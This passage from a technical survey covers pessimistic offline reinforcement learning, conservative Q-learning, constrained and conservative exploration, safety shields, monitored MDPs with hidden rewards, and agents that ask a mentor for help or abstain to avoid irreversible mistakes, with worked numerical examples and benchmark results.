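Suppose a record contains two actions. Action A averaged a reward of 0.60 over 10,000 trials, and action B averaged 0.70 over 4 trials. Each reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. For an action with n trials, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use a margin of error of

√(2·ln(4K/δ) / n)

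where K is the number of actions and δ is the accepted chance of error. With K = 2 and δ = 0.05, the bounds are:

| Action | Trials | Average reward | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| B | 4 | 0.70 | −0.89 | 2.29 |

An optimistic learner picks the action with the highest upper bound, which is B. This is sensible if the learner can keep interacting, because further trials will soon lower the bound if B is bad. Offline, there are no further trials, so the mistake stays in the policy. A pessimistic learner picks the action with the highest lower bound, which is A. If B's average stayed at 0.70, the pessimistic learner would pick B only after 584 trials.

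Pessimism is not obviously right when there are only two actions, because someone with no prior opinion about B would put the chance that it is better than A at about 58%. The case for pessimism is stronger when many actions have little data. Suppose the record also contains 100 actions that are all worth zero, with four trials each. The highest of their averages will typically be about 1.25, so a learner that picks the best average will almost always choose a worthless action over A. The same lucky data that inflate an action's estimate also cause the learner to choose it, a problem that *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls spurious correlation.

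A larger record does not necessarily help. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one action is worth 1 and the other 0, and the record contains the worse action only once. Even with unlimited data on the better action, a learner that compares averages picks the worse one about 16% of the time. Comparing lower bounds instead corrects this error.

They also prove that with N trials in total, the loss from choosing pessimistically is at most 4·√(C·ln(4K/δ)/N) with probability at least 1 − δ, provided N is at least 8·C·ln(2/δ). Here C is 1 divided by the share of trials in which the record's author chose the best action. In the example with two actions, this limits the loss to about 0.09 if A is better. If B is better, C is about 2,500 and the theorem applies only with about 74,000 trials or more, so it gives no guarantee for this record. The guarantee for pessimism therefore depends on the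 record's author having chosen good actions reasonably often.

### Pessimism over many steps

When a task has several steps, an overestimate at a late step also inflates the value of every earlier action that leads there. Jin and colleagues therefore apply a penalty at each step, working backwards from the last step, H. The value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

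They raise negative values to zero and cap each value at the largest reward still obtainable. The policy takes the action with the highest Q, and this Q becomes the value of the state when the calculation moves one step back. The penalty Γ must be at least as large as the error in the two estimates, for all states, actions and steps at once, with probability at least 1 − ξ. When it is, the policy's expected total reward falls short of the optimum by at most

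2 × (the sum of Γ over all steps, averaged over the paths that the optimal policy would take)

Gaps in the record thus do no harm where the optimal policy never goes. Suppose a task has 20 steps with a reward of at most 1 each. If Γ is 0.1 everywhere on the optimal path, the shortfall is at most 4. If the record contains nothing about the first step of that path, Γ there can be as large as the total reward, and the guarantee no longer limits the shortfall. Jin and colleagues prove that, for problems with a linear structure, no method can improve on theirs by more than factors that depend on the size of the problem and the number of steps.

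In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) concludes that reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions if the recorded data do not cover what a good policy would do. Steier therefore advises designers to measure coverage first and not to deploy the policy if coverage is poor.

The guarantee also assumes that the record comes from the same process that the policy will face, and that it includes the rewards. Many records lack most of the rewards. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, used data from brain implants for Parkinson's disease. The device recorded neural signals every second, but a score for slowness of movement was available only every 120 seconds. Their method fills in the missing rewards with low estimates and then applies ordinary reinforcement learning, without a further penalty for uncertainty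 about the next state. This works if the scored data cover the optimal policy and all the data, scored or not, cover whatever any policy might do.

### Conservative Q-learning

Reliable margins of error are hard to calculate for large neural networks. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the calculation by building pessimism into the training objective. Their method chooses the value function Q that minimizes

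α·(average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions) + ½·(average squared prediction error)

The first term, weighted by α, lowers the values of actions that the policy favours and raises those of actions in the record. The second term is standard and compares Q with the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

If Q is a simple table, setting the slope of this objective to zero shows what the first term does:

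new Q(s, a) = standard update − α·(π/β − 1)

Here π is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and β is that action's share of the recorded actions in s. Suppose the record contains one action 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, and the policy picks each half the time. The rare action loses 9α and the common one gains 0.47α. The average penalty, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, is about 4.3α. This average is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals β for every action.

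The lower-bound theorem follows from this average. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every recorded state,

estimated value of the policy ≤ true value − α·(discounted sum of the average penalties) + sampling error

If α is large enough, the penalty outweighs the sampling error, and the estimate is below the true value. The sampling error shrinks as the record grows, so a larger record needs a smaller α. The bound applies to the policy's average value in each state, not to each action, so the method may overvalue common actions like the one above. For simplicity, the proof also assumes that every action occurs in every recorded state, which is unrealistic for large problems. A low estimate of the average reward also does not limit how bad the worst outcome can be.

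The 2020 benchmark results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from D4RL, a collection of recorded data for simulated robots, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. In a medium-sized maze, one version of conservative Q-learning scored 61.2 and another only 4.6, while all the earlier methods in the comparison scored 0. On a walking robot with a mixture of mediocre and expert data, conservative Q-learning scored 98.7, compared with 11.3 for the best alternative. On data from a hopping robot that moved at random, it scored 10.8 and an older method scored 12.0.

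Later methods score considerably higher than conservative Q-learning. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) lists average scores on twelve D4RL locomotion datasets of 61.6 for conservative Q-learning and 83.6 for VIPO, a 2025 method that also uses a penalty. These scores are not directly comparable with those in Kumar and colleagues' paper. For a running robot with mixed data, for example, Kumar and colleagues reported 62.4 for conservative Q-learning, while the newer paper lists 95.0.

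### Offline learning without a penalty

In a paper first released in December 2025, Ni and colleagues challenge the idea that offline learning needs pessimism. Their first example is a choice between two actions, repeated over 100 rounds. The training data show that one action gives an average reward of 0.5 and include nothing about the other. A sufficiently pessimistic agent never tries the unknown action, whereas their agent tries it briefly during deployment and then settles on whichever action looks better.

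Suppose the known action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the unknown action gives either 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Over 100 steps, an agent that tries the unknown action ten times and then chooses the better action receives a total of 80 or 47, an average of 63.5, while the pessimistic agent receives 50. If the agent stops observing its rewards, it can't tell after the ten trials which action is better. Returning to the known action then gives a total of 53 or 47, an average of 50, which is the same as never trying the unknown action. The agent's advantage therefore comes entirely from feedback during deployment, which a standard offline policy doesn't use.

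For larger tasks, the algorithm NEUBAY trains 100 models of the environment on the recorded data. Each simulated run uses one model, and the agent remembers past states, actions and rewards so that it can adapt to that model. It learns to maximize the average reward across models instead of the worst case. Short simulations did badly because they rely heavily on the estimated value of their final state, which tends to be too high without a penalty. NEUBAY therefore runs each simulation, often for hundreds of steps, until the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. This cut-off is a form of caution because it keeps the agent from training on the least reliable predictions.

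Ni and colleagues tested it on 33 datasets. The table compares its average scores with those of the best model-based method that uses pessimism.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant robot in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY achieved the highest score so far on seven datasets, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with low-quality data or moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. Pessimism still scores higher on average on all four benchmarks, so the results show that pessimism is sometimes unnecessary, not that it is generally harmful.

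A more direct test of pessimism is to add a penalty to NEUBAY and leave everything else unchanged:

| Strength of the penalty | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

Strong penalties lowered the average scores, but the effect varied widely between datasets. On one dataset for the hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The test also favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for that version. They tuned two settings per dataset by running the policies in the true environment. This is common in the field, and the competing methods did it too, but a real offline learner would not have that feedback.

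There is still a case for pessimism. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding a pessimistic strategy to other offline methods improved their results. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalty in safety-critical applications.

### Staying within limits while learning

An agent that learns by interacting can correct its mistakes, but it may do harm first. Safe learning methods limit this harm, and most of them need a feedback signal of their own.

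In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step and must keep the expected total cost below a limit. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) cites Altman's 1999 work as an early example of such constraints. A common method multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

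If the cost signal stops and the software records the missing costs as zero, the penalty weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier) falls even though the real costs continue. Suppose the cost limit is 0.1 per step and each update changes the weight by a tenth of the difference between the measured cost and the limit. A weight of 2 then reaches zero after 200 updates, and the agent ignores the cost from then on. Freezing the weight during the outage prevents this, but the agent still cannot check whether its policy meets the limit.

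In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and the state never changes. Conservative bandits use a known default as a safeguard. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that wants to test new versions of its website without losing more than 10% of its revenue at any time. The paper's algorithm keeps a budget, which is the reward earned so far minus 90% of what the default would have earned. Since the true average rewards are unknown, it uses lower bounds for the alternatives. It tries the most promising alternative only if the budget would not fall below zero, and otherwise uses the default.

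If the default earns 0.5 per round, each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. Trying an action with a lower bound of zero uses up 0.45, so the agent must use the default nine times before each such trial. Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm meets the revenue limit in every round with high probability, but it learns more slowly. In their bound, the extra loss is inversely proportional to the permitted shortfall, so reducing the shortfall from 10% to 1% makes the extra loss about ten times as large.

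If the rewards stop arriving and the algorithm skips the missing values, default rounds still add to the budget because the agent already has the default's average. The agent keeps trying the same unknown action in every tenth round indefinitely and learns nothing from it. The revenue limit still holds if the environment has not changed, but up to 10% of the revenue goes to useless tests. If the software instead records the missing rewards as zeros, the alternatives all start to look bad and the agent eventually returns to the default for good. This recording error makes the agent more careful, but it makes the agent with the cost limit less careful because a recorded cost of zero looks ideal.

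Returning to the default policy is less reliable when actions change the state, because exploration may leave the agent in a state from which even the default performs badly for a while. Garcelon and colleagues therefore estimate the reward of a whole policy before running it. At the start of each episode, their algorithm calculates an optimistic policy and a low estimate of its reward. It runs this policy only if a cautious estimate of the total reward, including this episode, stays above the required share of what the default would have earned.

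Their proof assumes that the agent can eventually reach every state from every other state, whatever policy it follows. This assumption rules out permanent damage, which is often the main reason to want a safe method. The method also needs state readings for both learning and acting. Without them, the agent cannot properly follow even the default policy, which chooses actions based on the state.

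### Shields

A shield is a separate program that blocks forbidden actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) places it either before the learner, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after the learner, where it replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe. To build a shield, designers model the environment as an opponent and calculate which actions in each state allow the agent to avoid unsafe states from then on. If no action is permitted, the version in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) switches to a default policy.

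Shields of this kind need the current state and a model of the environment but no rewards, so losing the reward signal does not weaken them. Rewards are also a poor substitute for a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests in a grid world where an agent can slip into lava. The agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, while agents with a shield had few accidents.

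An agent trained with a shield is not necessarily safe without one. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), policies trained with a shield committed more violations after its removal than policies trained without one, probably because the agent had never experienced the consequences of the blocked actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), however, agents continued to perform well after the shield was switched off, especially if this happened gradually, and they committed fewer violations than agents that never had a shield. Only agents with an active shield committed no violations. A shield that fails during deployment is therefore a serious loss, even if the agent has trained with it for a long time.

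State readings can also arrive late. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield for this case. The shield uses the last reading and the actions taken since then to work out every state the system could now be in, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian can move one metre in each half-second step, so with a three-step delay the pedestrian could be anywhere within three metres of the last known position. With longer delays, the shield made the car brake earlier and for longer.

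Tests with a second car produced no collisions, and tests with pedestrians produced no violations of the safety rule. However, the simplified model used for the pedestrian shield occasionally had no safe action left. The guarantee also covers only delays up to a chosen maximum. If a sensor freezes permanently, a shield built for delays of up to three steps keeps permitting actions that are safe if the pedestrian is still near the last recorded position, even though the pedestrian may now be far from it.

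Whether a shield can keep a plant safe during a permanent outage depends on the plant. Suppose the one-state plant has b = 1, disturbances of at most 0.5 per step and a breaking point five units from the target. After an exact reading, the controller cancels the forecast deviation at each step, so only the accumulated disturbances remain. For a = 1.2, these can reach 4.96 after six steps and 6.46 after seven, so no actions can guarantee safety beyond the sixth step. For a = 0.9, they can approach 5 but never exceed it, so the shield can keep the plant safe without further readings. Similarly, braking works for the car because a stopped car stays where it is.

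### Familiar actions and weak actions

Pessimism and caution in control theory both respond to uncertainty, but they favour different actions. The cautious rule weakens a command when the plant gain is uncertain, whereas pessimistic learning moves the policy toward the actions in the record. If action A in the first example were hard braking and action B gentle braking, pessimism would choose hard braking. The two approaches agree only if the record consists mostly of weak actions.

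Halting is also an action, and the training data may not include it. If operators never shut a machine down, the method of Jin and colleagues gives halting a value of zero, the lowest possible. Conventional brain stimulators, as Zhu and colleagues explain, stimulate constantly at a strength set by a physician, regardless of the patient's symptoms. A pessimistic learner trained on data from these devices would tend to keep stimulating, because the data contain little about stopping. This may well be right for a patient whose symptoms would otherwise return, but the learner would choose stimulation because it is familiar, not because it is gentle.

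Pessimism can also prevent learning when feedback is available. A learner that applies the lower-bound rule to the two actions at every step will keep choosing A and never try B a fifth time. This resembles turn-off in cautious controllers, except that the repeated action may be a strong one.

An ordinary offline policy is fixed before deployment and chooses each action from the current state reading. Its pessimism concerns gaps in the old record, not the reliability of the current reading. If rewards disappear during deployment, its behaviour does not change, because it does not use them at that stage. If the state reading freezes, the policy keeps repeating the action it chooses for that reading. Pessimism would not help with the stuck thermostat from the opening example. The record may contain thousands of hours at 19 °C, in which case the penalty for switching the boiler on would be close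 to its minimum.

A designer could add the age of the last reading to the state, so that long outages count as unfamiliar. This helps only if the recorded data include outages. Otherwise, every action during an outage is equally unfamiliar, and penalizing them all equally does not change which one ranks highest. In the method of Jin and colleagues, a large enough penalty sets the value of every such action to zero, so the policy may choose any of them, including the most forceful one.

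## Reinforcement learning when feedback is hidden, must be bought, or never comes

An agent that learns while it acts depends on receiving rewards, unlike an offline policy. When rewards are missing, it can sometimes pay for a measurement or ask a person. If the agent can recover from its mistakes, the best plan is usually to buy feedback early and stop buying it once it has learned enough. If a single mistake can be irreversible, the agent needs either a competent person to ask or a way to do nothing without causing harm.

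### Rewards behind a monitor

A monitored Markov decision process, in which the agent sometimes sees ⊥ instead of a reward, consists of an environment and a monitor. The environment is a standard Markov decision process. The monitor is a second process with its own states, actions and rewards, and it determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward. At each step, the agent chooses an action for each part, and it tries to maximise the discounted sum of both rewards. It always sees the monitor's reward, which is often a penalty. The monitor can hide the environment's reward but not falsify it, so the model does not cover cases where feedback fails without the agent being able to tell.

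Hidden rewards still count towards the agent's total. The agent's actions can affect which rewards it sees, either immediately by asking for a score or later by walking to a button that turns on the monitor. Such actions have a dual effect, although some change only what the agent knows.

### Why an optimistic agent never pays to look

Optimistic exploration works when an agent can see its rewards, because low rewards correct its overestimates. *Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a corridor with two coins to explain why it fails when rewards are hidden.

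Suppose the small coin is one step to the left and worth 0.1, and the large coin is four steps to the right and worth 1. The agent initially values both at 1, and its discount factor is 0.99. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which reduces its reward by at least 0.2. It therefore estimates the value of going left at 1, going right at 0.97, and pushing the button before going right at no more than 0.77. The agent goes left, receives 0.1 and sees ⊥. Its estimate stays at 1, so it goes left again in every later episode.

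Adding other kinds of feedback does not necessarily help. Parisi and colleagues consider a version in which every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin. The optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner. Similarly, agents that act on a randomly sampled guess about the world never push the button if pushing it is a waste in every world they consider possible.

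Recording an unseen reward (⊥) as zero causes a different mistake, in which the agent asks for feedback it doesn't need. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulated a robot that waters eight plants in a 10-by-10 grid room. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for each step in which it asks to see its reward. When unseen rewards are recorded as zero, watering a dry plant appears to earn 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it. The agent trained this way asked for monitoring at every step. Over a 100-step episode, it would lose 20 by doing so, while all the watering the plants need earns only about 21. A second agent, which discarded the steps with unseen rewards, asked for monitoring whenever it watered a plant. A third filled in the unseen rewards with predictions from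 a neural network trained on the rewards it had seen. It soon stopped asking for monitoring and learned a nearly optimal policy.

### Exploring without relying on rewards

Predictions can fill the gaps only if the agent has seen enough rewards to learn from. Parisi and colleagues therefore separate exploration from the estimated rewards. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state and makes the least-tried pair its goal. It then divides the logarithm of the total number of steps by the goal's count. If the result is above a threshold, the agent travels to the goal. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1, each pair needs about 7 visits by step 1,000 and 14 by step 1,000,000, so the share of time spent exploring falls towards zero. To learn how to reach a goal, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for getting there, and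 no monitor can hide that reward.

Parisi and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with a large coin worth 1 and distracting coins worth 0.1. One monitor hid half of the non-zero rewards at random. The others imposed a penalty of 0.2 and, to see rewards, required the agent to ask, push a button, find whichever expert was available, or carry out a correct sequence of actions. The best policy never used a monitor, but an agent could not learn that policy if it stopped using the monitor too early. They compared their method with five others, including optimism and random exploration, over 100 runs each. Only theirs found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor. Optimism did best when all rewards were visible and actions had predictable effects, but hiding half of the non-zero rewards at random made it settle on worse policies.

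This proof, like that of Garcelon and colleagues, assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. The method also tries every action in every state, so it is unsuitable where an action can break the plant.

### Rewards that never become visible

If the agent can never see some reward, it cannot learn which policy is best by exploring. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* adopts the minimax policy, which is the best policy if every reward that the agent can never observe has the lowest possible value. Suppose one path leads to gold, a second to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. If the agent can never see what the third path brings, it takes the gold. The agent is pessimistic only about rewards that it has failed to observe.

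The difficulty is to tell rewards that are never visible from those that are rarely visible. An agent that assumes the worst too early will avoid the places where it might have seen a reward. The paper's algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In "optimize" episodes, it assumes the worst about unseen rewards. In "observe" episodes, it seeks them out, with a bonus based on how likely they still are to appear. After n attempts without seeing the reward, the highest plausible chance of seeing it on the next attempt is

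1 − e^(−β/n)

where β sets the level of confidence. With β = 3, this is 95% after one attempt, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total.

The paper also proves the first limit on how long such learning takes. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps on which the policy is more than ε worse than the minimax policy is at most proportional to

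(states × actions × longest episode) / (ε³·(1 − γ)⁵·ρ)

Here ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If a reward appears 5% of the time, the limit is twenty times as high as if it always appeared, and the paper shows that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ρ. The limit is far too loose for planning, because a discount factor of γ = 0.99 alone multiplies it by ten billion.

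In the main experiment, an agent crosses a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and several cells whose reward is always hidden. The new algorithm learned to reach the chest and avoid the cells with hidden rewards, even when the monitor revealed only 5% of rewards. It needed about 30% fewer steps when given the monitor's rules in advance. The method of Parisi and colleagues kept visiting the cells with hidden rewards because nothing corrected its initial random guess about them. The new algorithm did better on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and equally well on the other 5.

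The grid favors pessimism, however, because the hidden cells were worth −10. The minimax policy would have avoided them even if they had been worth 1. Part of the advantage also comes from the initial estimates, since the older method eventually learns the minimax policy if those are low. Pessimism cannot help if the agent never sees any reward, because every action then has the same worst case.

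### Guessing from watched places to unwatched ones

Assuming the worst about unseen cases can be wasteful when they resemble familiar ones. In another test by Mohammedalamen and Bowling, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. A method that treats each state separately cannot learn whether to water the plants on the right. But their neural network applied what it had learned on the left to the right, and the robot watered the plants about equally well on both sides.

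They then put cacti in the right half, where watering one carried a hidden penalty of 1. The robot watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants, even though the network's input distinguished the two. The robot had never observed a penalty for watering a cactus, and the network generalized from ordinary plants to cacti.

As a remedy, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. To choose a policy, their method repeatedly draws ten models and maximises the average reward under the worst few. This time the left half contained both plants and cacti, and the right half also contained unfamiliar plants. The original robot watered one unfamiliar kind about four times per episode, and the cautious versions watered it about a fifth as often. They watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often, so caution redirected the robot's effort rather than reducing it. The experiment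 did not measure whether the unfamiliar plants needed water. It also did not recreate the earlier failure, because the robot could now see the penalty for watering cacti.

### Asking only when the estimate is poor

If a score takes a lot of resources to obtain but is always available, an agent can limit its requests to times when it is unsure. Satici and Roberts (2025), in *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting*, calculate the agent's confidence from how clearly it prefers one action and how precisely its reward model predicts the score. If the confidence is 0.25 or lower, the agent requests the real score. Otherwise, it learns from the predicted one.

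An agent can be confident and wrong, so most versions also reduce its confidence the longer it goes without a real reward. One version divides the confidence by 1 + n, where n is the number of steps since the last real reward. Even a fully confident agent then asks for a reward at least every fourth step. The table gives the median score and the number of rewards the agent needed to learn each task.

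| Task | Reward at every step | Confidence rule with forced requests | Confidence rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a key and a lock | 996 with 226,000 | 967 with 123,000 | 997 with 116,000 |
| Robot pushing a block | −9.7 with 961,000 | −9.0 with 216,000 | Success rate below 20% |
| Parking a car | −5.53 with 431,000 | −5.51 with 101,000 | −9.15 with 27,000 |

With forced requests, the agent matched or nearly matched the ordinary learner while using 23% to 54% of the rewards. Without them, it did badly on two of the three tasks. On the parking task, it stopped requesting rewards long before it had learned to park. Large reward models made this worse in the key-and-lock task, apparently because they fitted the first few rewards too closely and became overconfident.

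The confidence measure may contribute less than these figures suggest. For the robot and the car, the agent used about 23% of the rewards, close to the 25% it would use by asking every fourth step. The results tables for those two tasks include no agent on a fixed schedule. In the key-and-lock task, an agent on a similar schedule needed 180,000 rewards and scored 900, so the confidence measure did help there.

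The method also assumes that every request for feedback gets an answer. If the reward channel fails, the agent keeps losing confidence and requests feedback at every step, while it continues to train on its own predictions.

### When one mistake is final

All these methods let the agent try something bad and recover. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study errors that nobody can repair. In each round, the agent sees an input and chooses an action, and the payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The probability of surviving the whole run is the product of these payoffs. With a payoff of 0.999 in every round, the agent has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Raising that chance to 99% requires an average payoff of about 0.99999.

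The agent never sees these payoffs, because in reality one can observe only whether a disaster happened. It can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do with the current input. Regret is the mentor's probability of surviving the run minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

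They also assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. For some constant L, using the mentor's action for input x′ on input x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

Even so, the goal is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1. Their proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Which action is safe varies independently between sections, so asking about one section gives no information about the others. For example, take a million rounds, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and an agent that asks 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections and is wrong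 about half the time. Each mistake carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average, but after about 450,000 mistakes the agent's survival probability is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would be certain to survive.

### What makes asking sufficient

The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, meaning that its Littlestone dimension or its VC dimension is finite. A finite Littlestone dimension limits how many mistakes an adversary can force a good learner to make. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. If only the VC dimension is finite, they also assume that the environment doesn't concentrate its inputs too heavily in any small region.

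The algorithm combines a standard learning method called Hedge, which limits the number of mistakes, with a similarity check, which limits the harm from each one. Hedge gives more weight to candidate policies that agreed with the mentor's past answers, and picks one of them to propose an action. The agent takes that action if the mentor chose it before for a sufficiently similar input. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random from time to time to keep improving the weights.

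With n-dimensional inputs and a run of T rounds, the total regret is at most proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1))·log T, and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The total regret can fall as the run gets longer because the designer sets the similarity threshold in advance and makes it stricter for longer runs.

The algorithm never uses rewards, so losing them would not affect it. It depends entirely on accurate inputs and on the mentor.

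### From avoiding disaster to doing the job

A useful agent must do more than avoid catastrophe, and in most tasks its actions also change what it faces next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to full decision processes without resets. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two untested actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and an agent without help can only guess which is which.

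Many earlier guarantees avoid this problem by measuring performance only in the states the agent reaches. An agent stuck in Hell then counts as optimal, because nothing it does there makes a difference. Here, regret compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have received from the same starting point, so an agent in Hell has nearly the maximum regret.

The proof has three steps. First, a learner designed to see the correct answer every time can work with answers to only randomly chosen questions. Second, adding the similarity check turns it into a learner that avoids catastrophe. Third, any learner that reliably avoids catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. This last step divides the lost reward into two parts, one from reaching worse states than the mentor and one from choosing worse actions in the same states. Both parts stay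 small because the catastrophe guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including those that describe where an action leads.

Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, both the number of questions and the total lost reward grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows the resulting share of steps on which the agent asks.

| Dimensions of the input | One million steps | One billion steps |
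|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 18% | 7% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

The share goes to zero, but for realistic inputs it falls so slowly that the mentor would have to handle much of the task. Most of the questions are used to cover the space of possible inputs, and Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with recorded data to reduce the number.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

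Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each round, the agent either commits to a policy it already has or abstains. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and no information, while committing gives at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work for a fully familiar input, which the model places at the origin. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so at distance d it cannot fall below −L·d.

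This limit makes it possible to experiment safely near the origin. The algorithm always abstains beyond a distance of ln T and divides the trusted region within it into small cubes. In each cube it commits by default, and it abstains there permanently once the data show that committing is harmful. For a run of a million rounds with one-dimensional inputs, the trusted region extends to 13.8, and each cube is 0.01 wide. With L = 1, a single experiment can lose about 14 at most.

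The expected regret, compared with making the better choice in every round, is at most proportional to

(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·(probability of an input beyond ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term is the price of experimenting, and the second is the reward missed by abstaining on distant inputs. For any fixed distribution of inputs, regret per round goes to zero, but it may take a long time. With n = 1, L + σ² = 1 and no further constants, the first term is 1.9 million after a million rounds. An agent that always abstained would lose at most one million, so the bound only becomes informative after roughly 20 million rounds.

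Liaw and Plaut also prove that safe learning is impossible if every input is too far from the familiar ones. Suppose every input is at distance T, the number of rounds, and committing always earns 1 in one possible world and 1 − L·T in another. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, an agent that commits once to test loses 999 in the bad world, while an agent that never tests misses out on 1,000 in the good one. A single test can therefore lose about as much as the agent could ever gain from the answer, so no algorithm can guarantee that its regret per round goes to zero.

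This argument works only if the possible damage grows with the length of the run. If the distance stayed fixed, a long enough run would eventually make up for any failed test. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are therefore never truly irreparable, though some losses are too large to recover within a given run.

Losing rewards can make this algorithm less careful. A cube that produces no data never counts as harmful. If rewards stop arriving and the software skips the missing values, the agent therefore keeps committing in every cube it has not already ruled out. Recording the missing values as zeros doesn't help, because an average that moves toward zero does not indicate harm. The agent would need a separate rule to abstain when it stops receiving rewards.

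### When the assumptions fail

An agent guaranteed only to do about as well as its mentor can still be dangerous if the mentor would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a mentor who is nearly always safe. The mentor must also answer every question before the agent acts, which is hard to arrange when mentors are overloaded. The algorithm doesn't specify what to do if a question goes unanswered, and the agent asks precisely when it has no trustworthy action of its own. A wrong answer can do lasting damage because the agent stores it as a precedent and may then stop asking about similar inputs.

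Similarity is hard to measure. Two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But as Plaut and colleagues point out, if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to treat the two as very different. Their algorithm must recognise unfamiliar cases perfectly, which no current method can do, though it doesn't need a full description of what makes cases similar. The robot that watered cacti shows how a learned measure of similarity can fail.

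If a sensor freezes at a reading the agent has already asked about, the similarity check fails completely because every new situation looks familiar. The agent then asks only its occasional random questions. The mentor might notice the fault, but only by looking at the real situation instead of the agent's input.

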